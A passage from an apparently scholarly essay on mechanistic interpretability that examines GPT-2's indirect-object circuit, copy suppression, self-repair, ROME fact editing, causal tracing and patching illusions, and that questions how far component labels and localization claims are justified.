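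Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence introduces two people and then repeats the name of the one who gives or says something. The right answer is the name that appears only once. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the right name's score was 3.56 higher than the other name's, averaged over 100,000 sentences. The scores are logarithmic, so a lead of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, possibly because it scored the answers differently.

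The task can be done in three steps: find all the names, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implements these steps.

### One sentence, head by head

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the answer. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that replaces a head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but only along one route, such as the route from that head straight to the final scores. All the other heads keep their usual outputs, which separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

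They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes. In the example sentence, the heads do the following:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", copy information about the first "John", the word before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the same position |
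| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, "to", attend to the second "John" and pass on information that lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Matter mainly when the name movers are missing |

"Attend" is a technical term here. It means that a position gets a large share in the weighted average that the head computes.

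The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Their average attention to the right name was 0.59. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each of these heads would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads ("S" is for subject) pass on two pieces of information: where the repeated name first appeared, and which name it was. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The resulting lead of the right name roughly followed a simple formula:

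```
lead = 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name
```

Here "position" is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it indicates the other name's place. "Name" is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name, and −1 if it comes from the other name in the sentence. When both are correct, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured lead was 3.55. When only the position is reversed, it gives −1.32, and the measured lead was −0.99. The model then favored "John" even though the name information was correct, so the position information matters more than the name information.

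The recipe therefore describes the circuit only loosely. No head lists the names, and nothing removes "John", which stays in the residual stream while the name movers attend to it less. It would be more accurate to say that the circuit locates the first occurrence of the repeated name, attends to names at other positions, and copies them.

Both descriptions imply that the model should have trouble when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something to someone. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit, but the result supports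 the claim that the model relies on detecting duplicates. This claim is also safer than one based on the perfect alignments other researchers found between untrained models and an algorithm for this task, because it concerns the model's own heads and needs no learned translation.

The circuit leaves out the feed-forward layers, which ran normally in all of these experiments. The model could still do the task when Wang and colleagues ablated any one of these layers except the first, but not when they ablated all of the later ones together. Some of the computation may therefore happen in components that have no names.

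### What the circuit's scores measure

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit, the first of which is faithfulness. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. However, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit includes everything that matters.

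The completeness test checks whether the circuit is missing any heads that the model uses. If none are missing, ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should affect both equally. This was roughly true when Wang and colleagues ablated random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found some for which the circuit's lead and the model's lead differed by up to 3.09, almost as large as the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them.

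The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. For each head in the circuit, Wang and colleagues first ablated a suitable set of other heads, then found that ablating the head itself changed the lead by at least 1% of its original size. That threshold is low, and some heads barely exceeded it.

The 87% also depends on how the experimenters ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from single sentences instead of averages,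 and lower still when the ablation covered every position in the text.

The circuit's score even depends on whether we average the leads before or after calculating percentages. Suppose that on two sentences, the right name leads by 4 and 1 in the full model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if we first calculate a percentage for each sentence, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores.

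The circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual sentences. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's lead was close to zero there. Even within the middle half of the sentences, scores varied by up to 50 percentage points.

Some of these choices change what the experiment tests. Replacing a head's output with an average removes what varies between sentences, such as which name comes next, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a name comes next. A circuit that passes this test explains why the model predicts one name rather than another. To study why it predicts a name at all, Miller and colleagues recommend setting outputs to zero, which removes both kinds of information. They found the same ambiguity in the compiled network that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x". One of its connections carries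 only position numbers, which are the same for every input, so it counts as part of the circuit if the experimenter sets it to zero but not if the experimenter patches it from another input.

### What a name such as "name mover" adds

A measurement on sentences from 15 templates shows that a head attends to one name and raises that name's score. The label "name mover" also suggests that the head does the same thing in other text, that it does so with names in particular, and perhaps that this is what the head is for.

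The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such labels in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976). He called them "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program based on the ability the programmer hopes they have. In a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he gives the example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott said that such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He recommended calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

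GPT-2's heads also have neutral names, like G0034. One of the name movers, for example, is head 9.9, where the numbers give its layer and its place in that layer. Wang and colleagues chose their descriptive labels after the experiments, whereas McDermott's programmer chose one before the program could do anything. Their labels are therefore fair for the sentences Wang and colleagues tested, but people may rely on the labels and forget the measurements behind them.

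The name "S-inhibition heads" has already led to errors. Wang and colleagues found that these heads lower the name movers' *attention* to the repeated name, which affects that name's score only indirectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a response in which the language model GPT-5, working from memory, wrongly describes the heads as suppressing the score itself. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* likewise calls them responsible for suppressing the wrong answer. The word "inhibition" doesn't specify what is inhibited, and both descriptions give the most obvious interpretation.

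### One head across ordinary text

The best way to check a label is to study the head on other text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues did this in *Copy Suppression* (2023) for head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had found it puzzling that a head would lower the probability of the right answer. They speculated that it might "hedge", making the model less confident so that its mistakes would produce a lower loss.

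McDougall and colleagues looked at what the head does in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They found the following pattern, which they call copy suppression:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

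In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers the score for "Mary". "Mary" is the right answer here, but the head also lowers the scores of wrong predictions that repeat an earlier word, and on ordinary text it improves the model's predictions overall.

The head's weights support this account for most tokens in the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues calculated the effect of the head attending to each token alone. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores would fall most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a particular token. For 95.72% of tokens, its attention would be highest on that same token.

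They then measured how much of the head's behaviour the account explains. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, which moved the model's predictions 23.1% as far as completely ablating the head's direct effect did. By this measure, the account explains 76.9% of the effect. It doesn't cover exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly, and part of the test relied on a rule that keeps only the most strongly predicted 5% of earlier tokens. Even so, few labels for components of language models have passed a test on such varied text.

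The name "negative name mover" was therefore accurate but much too narrow. The head appeared to specialise in names because Wang and colleagues had studied it on sentences whose important words were names.

The head's purpose is harder to establish. McDougall and colleagues compared single heads and found that this one reduced overconfidence in the model's predictions, while most others increased it. That fits the idea of hedging, but renaming it a "calibration head" would not be clearly justified, because they point out that the effect on confidence could be a by-product. They also leave open why training produces such heads.

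### The same heads in a different task

The heads called name movers can also copy words that aren't names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model, and then gave that model a task about colours. In one example, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour. Of the 32 heads that mattered most in either task, 25 (78%) mattered in both. Most of the heads that copied names in one task copied colours in the other, so "mover" would be a better label than "name mover".

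The inhibition heads were less helpful. In the colour task they attended to all the colours, right and wrong, and patching them with values from another prompt slightly improved the answers. The model always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and mover heads exists outside the sentences Wang and colleagues studied. But the experimenters had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the result doesn't show that the model could nearly do the task by itself.

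### Backup heads without anyone on watch

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, they were surprised that the right name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads now had larger effects on the answer, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential "backup name movers". Four of them closely resemble the name movers, while the other four attend to the names in various ways.

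The name movers add their output to the residual stream, which later heads receive as input. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. Without the name movers' output, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its score. They apply the same fixed function to a different input. Saying that they "take over" when the name movers fail is therefore a metaphor. Unlike an understudy replacing a sick actor, they do not learn of the failure and decide to step in.

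The negative heads also compensate, by lowering the score of "Mary" less. They attend more to a name that the model is already predicting, so they attend less to "Mary" when the name movers no longer predict it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to these two heads. The researchers understand the backup heads less well, since most of these seem to respond to some part of the name movers' output other than the part that directly encodes the predicted name.

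Researchers call such compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They compared how much a head directly adds to the right word's score with how much that score drops when the head is ablated. If the head adds 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the right word scored higher without the head.

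Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from a step that involves no later heads. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. The division has this effect without detecting that a head is missing. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, to which one head contributes 0.5. Without the head, the score should be 9.5. If the smaller divisor makes every remaining contribution grow by 2%, the score is 9.69, which recovers more than a third of the drop.

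A weaker claim is that training shaped the backup heads to be backups, even if they can't detect that another head has failed. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might have done this, because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors networks that can cope with the loss. But Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues say were trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation, and it is safest to use "backup" only to describe what happens after an ablation.

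Ablation alone is misleading here, as it was for unit A and its duplicate in the toy network. The name movers produce most of the lead in a normal run, even though the model performs almost as well without them. Path patching reveals their contribution because it keeps the other heads' outputs fixed, as Woodward's account of causation allows. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that if the effect of removing one head depends on whether another is present, importance isn't a property of the head alone.

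Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found such dependence on a large scale in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave every head an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) and trained the gates to improve performance on a task, once with a slight pressure to keep heads on and once with a slight pressure to turn them off. A head that stays on both times helps with the task, one that stays off both times interferes, and one that is on or off depending on the pressure is irrelevant.

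When Nam and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds, the results for single heads often changed. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run. On questions about syntax, fewer than 2% of heads helped in every run. On mathematical problems, 18% to 38% did, depending on the model. Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head may help or hinder depending on which others are active.

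This is a bigger problem for labels that describe a head's contribution to a task, such as "helpful for syntax", than for labels that describe what a head does with its input, such as "copy suppression". Head 10.7 could lower the score of a repeated word in the same way in two settings and help in only one. Nam and colleagues' method can't test the second kind of label because it doesn't show what a head computes.

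### Do psychological words fit only whole persons?

Even if a label passed all of these tests, Bennett and Hacker would object to it if it contained a psychological word. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of describing a part with a word that makes sense only for the whole. We can tell from how people behave that they see, decide and identify things, but neither a brain nor an attention head behaves in these ways. On this view, "the head identifies the repeated name" is meaningless rather than false, because nothing could count as its being true. The objection would presumably apply to GPT-2 as a whole too, since it isn't a living creature.

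A related worry is that such explanations are circular. If we explain how a person recognises faces by supposing that there is a small recogniser in the brain, we still have to explain how the small recogniser works. Dennett answered in *Brainstorms* (1978) that supposing such parts is harmless if each has a simpler job than the whole and is explained by still simpler parts, until the jobs are so simple that a machine can obviously do them. An inner recogniser that could do everything the person can would explain nothing. The philosopher William Lycan developed the idea in *Consciousness* (1987), which describes the mind as a hierarchy of such parts with many levels between the person and the nerve cell.

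The name circuit is a small example of this kind of explanation. It is supposed to explain how GPT-2 picks out the indirect object of a sentence, but no single head needs that ability. One head matches a token with an earlier copy of itself, another passes on a position, and a third copies whatever it attends to. Each of these jobs consists of multiplying and adding numbers.

An explanation is unfinished if it gives a part a task that itself needs explaining. Wang and colleagues write that one backup head "seems to track and copy subjects of clauses". To do that, the head would have to identify grammatical subjects, and we would need to know how. In an appendix, they describe the same head more plainly as attending to the repeated name and lowering that name's score, which leaves much less to explain.

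Dennett and Lycan's reply removes the circularity, but it doesn't prove that heads literally identify anything. Bennett and Hacker could accept every experiment on the circuit and still insist on different verbs. For most of the heads, researchers could change the verbs without losing any information, replacing "attends to" with a share of a weighted average and "copies" with a rise in a token's score. They can't yet replace "tracks subjects" this way, because nobody has written down the calculation. Under Figdor's literalism, the psychological verbs make claims that might be true, but the experiments on this circuit don't depend on their being true.

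## Locating facts in language models: components as separate causes

The name circuit in GPT-2 copies its answer from the sentence, but a model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" has to get the answer from its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store such facts, and that changing a single layer can rewrite one. This describes the layer as a discrete cause, which is literally true only if the layer makes a difference to the answer and is separable from the rest of the network.

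### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the location of a fact with a method they call causal tracing. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter records every activation.
2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
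3. **Restoration run.** The experimenter repeats the corrupted run, but gives one activation its value from the clean run and lets the rest of the model continue from there.

The effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If the noise lowers the probability from 90% to 10% and restoring one activation raises it to 50%, the effect is 40 percentage points.

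In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points at this position and attention only 1.6. Activations just before the answer also had large effects, which is less surprising because the model has mostly computed its answer by then.

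Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration runs with the outputs of the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. This is good evidence that the answer depends on what the feed-forward layers in between do with the subject's name.

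They concluded that these layers take a representation of the subject as input and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, so even the original proposal did not require a fact to be stored in one particular layer.

### Rewriting a fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to move the Space Needle to Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one of the two weight matrices in a single feed-forward layer. It treats the matrix as a lookup table that turns "keys" (activations that identify a subject) into "values" (outputs that represent facts about it). An edit has three steps:

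1. **Find the key.** Run the model on several short texts ending in "Space Needle" and average the activations inside the layer at the last token.
2. **Find the value.** Search for an output of the layer that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. **Insert the pair.** Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

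A much smaller lookup table shows why the last condition matters. Suppose a layer has two weights, 3 and 2, and the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0). The output is 3. To get 7 instead, we can add 4 to the first weight. A subject with the key (0, 1) still gives 2, but one with the key (0.5, 1) now gives 5.5 instead of 3.5. ROME uses statistics about keys in Wikipedia text to choose a change that limits these side effects.

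The edits worked well. In a test of 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it didn't describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor.

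ROME changes something slightly narrower than a fact. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so each direction needs its own edit. Meng and colleagues therefore mostly write about "factual associations", which is more accurate.

The success of the edits is also weaker evidence about storage than it appears. The second step searches for whatever output produces "Paris", so it shows that the layer can be made to supply the new answer, but not that the same layer supplied the old one. As a further argument, Meng and colleagues pointed out that edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest effects.

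### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

That comparison used averages over many facts. A middle layer might be the best place to edit every fact even if different facts trace to different layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore checked facts individually, using 652 that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

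For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. They then edited the fact at the same layers and calculated a rewrite score:

```
rewrite score = (new answer's probability after − before) / (1 − before)
```

If an edit raises the probability of the false answer from 0.10 to 0.91, the score is 0.81/0.90, or 0.9. If tracing finds the right place to edit, layers with larger tracing effects should have higher scores.

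The correlation between the tracing effect and the editing scores was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures are limited because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

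Tracing helped noticeably with only one goal, making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that closely resembles causal tracing itself. Even for this goal, editing an early-to-middle layer regardless of the tracing results worked better than following them.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing does show where the model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt, but that is a different question from where to intervene. An edit at one layer may override what the other layers contribute. Tracing did help identify the subject's last token as a good position for edits.

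Some users of ROME now skip the causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in language models, applies ROME at a software package's default layer. It still describes ROME as identifying the layers and neurons "responsible for recalling facts", although it did not carry out that step.

### Six claims about one component

"This layer stores the fact" tends to run together several claims that need different evidence:

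| Claim about the layer | What would support it | Results for middle feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about the fact | Reading the fact from its activations, or restoring them in a damaged run | Supported by causal tracing |
| It is sufficient for the answer | Restoring it alone brings the answer back | Partly: restoration recovers some of the lost probability |
| It is necessary for the answer | Ablating it in a normal run removes the answer | Not tested by restoration |
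| It mediates the subject's effect on the answer | Blocking it stops an effect that would otherwise get through | Supported on average by the runs with frozen layers |
| It stores the fact | Its weights supply this fact in normal runs, and other weights don't | Not established by tracing or editing |
| It is the best place to change the fact | Making the same edit at many layers | Often true, but tracing doesn't predict it for a given fact |

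The difference between necessary and sufficient is easiest to see with two parts, a and b, that both have the value 1. Suppose the output of a network is the sum of the two, the larger of the two, or their product:

| Output | Normal run | Without a | Without b | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a × b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the sum, removing either part halves the output, so we can reasonably say that each contributes 50%. The maximum behaves like unit A and its duplicate, in that the two effects add up to 0% even though the parts together produce the whole output. With the product, removing either part eliminates the whole output, so the effects add up to 200%. We could assign each part half in all three cases, but then the number wouldn't distinguish parts that can replace each other from parts that only work together.

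Ablation and restoration can give opposite answers from the same run. Restoring only a after removing both parts sets a to 1 and b to 0, as does removing b from the normal run. If the output is max(a, b), this run gives 1. Comparing it with the normal run shows that b isn't necessary, and comparing it with the run with neither part shows that a is sufficient. If the output is a × b, the run gives 0, so b is necessary and a isn't sufficient.

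Large networks contain both arrangements. GPT-2's backup heads resemble the maximum, while a head that needs another head's output to find the right word resembles the product. Restoring one layer can therefore have a large effect even when restoring any of several other layers would have an equally large one, and it can have a small effect even when that layer is indispensable.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

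The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a three-level hierarchy, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. At the first level, we ask what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. At the second, we ask whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. At the third, we ask whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. Evidence from one level is generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

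Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the hierarchy to neural networks in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association.** If a pattern of activations predicts refusal, we may say that refusal can be read from that layer. We may not say that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention.** If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, we may say that this change affects refusal on the prompts we tested. We may not say that we have found *the* refusal mechanism.
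- **Counterfactual.** If the model complied with one particular harmful request, we may ask which change would have made it refuse that request. The answer need not apply to any other.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. For example, researchers wrote that a component "encodes" something, or called a circuit "the" circuit, on the basis of patching alone. The figure depends on how one reads ordinary verbs, and Joshi and colleagues present the study as a pilot. They attribute the overstatement to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results.

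Saying that a layer "carries information" about a fact can be a claim about association. "Ablating this layer lowers accuracy" is a claim about intervention. "This layer was necessary for the model's answer to this prompt" is a counterfactual claim, which average results can't establish. For example, suppose a model gets 50 of 100 prompts right, and ablating a layer makes every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. Average accuracy stays at 50%, even though the layer was necessary for every original answer.

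*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines a counterfactual as the outcome when we set one variable differently but keep all the background noise the same. An experimenter can do this with a network by rerunning the same prompt with one layer ablated and any random choices held fixed. Nobody can do it with a patient, who can't both take and skip an aspirin on the same afternoon. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for a single run of a network. They allow a counterfactual conclusion about that run, and they list the question of when activation patching amounts to counterfactual evidence as an open problem.

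Their caution is much more justified for claims about concepts. "If the model hadn't known where the Space Needle is, it would have said Portland" is not about one specified activation, so to test it we would have to know which change to the network removes that knowledge and leaves everything else in place. Joshi and colleagues also treat uniqueness as a separate requirement, since showing that one layer was necessary doesn't rule out that others were too.

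### Patching one direction

Patching a whole layer is imprecise, so researchers also patch single directions within a layer. They often find the direction by training, using distributed alignment search (DAS). Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the model's answer through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three units. Units 1 and 3 both take the value x, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so nothing uses unit 1, and unit 2 would matter if it ever changed. The following patches use values from the input 5 in a run on the input 1:

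| What the experimenter patches | Units 1, 2, 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction midway between units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch looks as successful as patching unit 3, which actually passes the input along. It works because unit 1 makes the combined direction differ between the two inputs, and unit 2 makes that direction affect the output. Patching copies the difference along the whole direction, so it moves unit 2 away from 0 for the first time.

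Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of predicting a name. DAS found a direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8 that seemed to carry the position of the repeated name. Patching it reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire feed-forward layer slightly increased the lead. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the rest of the model, the reduction was 13.5%. The layer has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later computation.

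A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Patching it reduced the lead by 140.7%, which means the wrong name usually ended up ahead. Removing the part of the direction that the name movers can't receive made little difference. So the problem doesn't affect every patched direction.

Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for facts. A patch along a single direction could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole feed-forward layer had a negligible effect. In layers 20 to 35, ROME edits were nearly equivalent to interventions along one such direction, and these interventions failed almost completely without the part of the direction that has no effect by itself. This could explain Hase and colleagues' result, because an edit can succeed by activating an inactive pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. Makelov and colleagues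 don't object to editing a model this way, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but it is a mistake to infer from the edit's success where the fact was stored before.

### Is the result an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They don't deny that such directions are common, but regard them as ordinary facts about the geometry of activations, which an interpretability method ought to find.

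One of their arguments is that unit 3, the genuine pathway in the three-unit network, also fails the test for illusions. They remove the part of unit 3's direction that cannot affect the output, patch along what is left, and get 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale the remaining direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires. With the correct length, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the output is a single number and only one direction can affect it. The small network is therefore useful for explaining how a misleading patch works, but not for checking whether this test detects one.

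Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in GPT-2's feed-forward layer made the model give the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the right name's lead over the other can shrink by a large percentage without changing the model's answer. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves, but the model still chooses it. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that accounts for almost half of the lead matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

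Makelov and colleagues trained each direction for the factual patches on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may encode only "give the other answer" and would probably fail on other facts. This objection seems right, and it limits what the factual experiment shows about directions trained on many examples. It matters less for the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

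Wu and colleagues' own experiments also make single causes look less plausible. They searched each attention head in layer 8 for the position of the repeated name, and no head scored above zero alone. The two heads in that layer that Wang and colleagues had singled out scored below 20% together, while the residual stream after the layer scored about 70%. These scores count only changed answers, so they show that none of these heads controls the answer alone, but a head that scores zero can still contribute part of the information.

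The disagreement is partly about which claim the patch is meant to support. There is no illusion if the claim is only that changing this direction can change the answer. But the negligible effect of patching the whole layer is strong evidence against the claim that the model uses this direction to pass on the position of a name in normal runs. The layer could still contain two directions with opposite effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't exclude this, but they found similar directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which makes a learned pair of cancelling signals an unlikely explanation.

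### States that no input produces

The misleading patch put the three-unit network into the state 3, 2, 1, which no input could produce because unit 2 is always 0 without the patch. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common methods often produce unnatural activations too. It tested DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches along the average difference between two groups of activations. With all three, the patched activations differed from natural ones by more than two natural samples differ from each other. This could happen even when the patched model gave the expected answers.

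An unnatural state isn't always a problem. Patching unit 3 alone produces 1, 0, 5, which is also impossible in a normal run because units 1 and 3 are always equal. This patch still identifies the right pathway, since nothing uses unit 1. An unnatural state becomes a problem when the unnatural part affects the output, as it does through unit 2. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter needs to know what later parts of the network respond to, and measuring the state's distance from the natural distribution doesn't show this.

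Causal tracing adds noise to the representation of the subject's name at the network's input. This noise is three times as large as the usual variation in such representations, so the corrupted run doesn't correspond to any real text. A restoration effect measures how much restoring a layer's original state reverses this artificial damage, which may differ from what the layer contributes when the model reads an ordinary sentence.

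### Looking for separate parts in the weights

All of these experiments begin with parts that somebody chose, such as layers, heads or directions, and the result can depend on that choice. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we describe the three-unit network with rotated axes, the misleading direction becomes the genuine pathway. They prefer the usual division of a transformer because attention heads and feed-forward layers seem to do different kinds of work.

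Parameter decomposition tries to find the division in the network itself by splitting the weights, rather than the activations, into components. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The components must sum to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

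The network for the distance between two numbers splits naturally into two components of this kind. One consists of all the weights into and out of unit A, and the other of those into and out of unit B. We can delete B's component on the inputs 5 and 2, or A's on the inputs 2 and 5, and still get 3. In larger networks, a component can extend over many units and layers, and several components can share the same units.

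Braun and colleagues applied APD only to toy models and acknowledged that scaling it up was still a challenge. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a more practical successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which uses simpler components and learns how important each one is for a given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces adversarial parameter decomposition to address some of the earlier versions' shortcomings.

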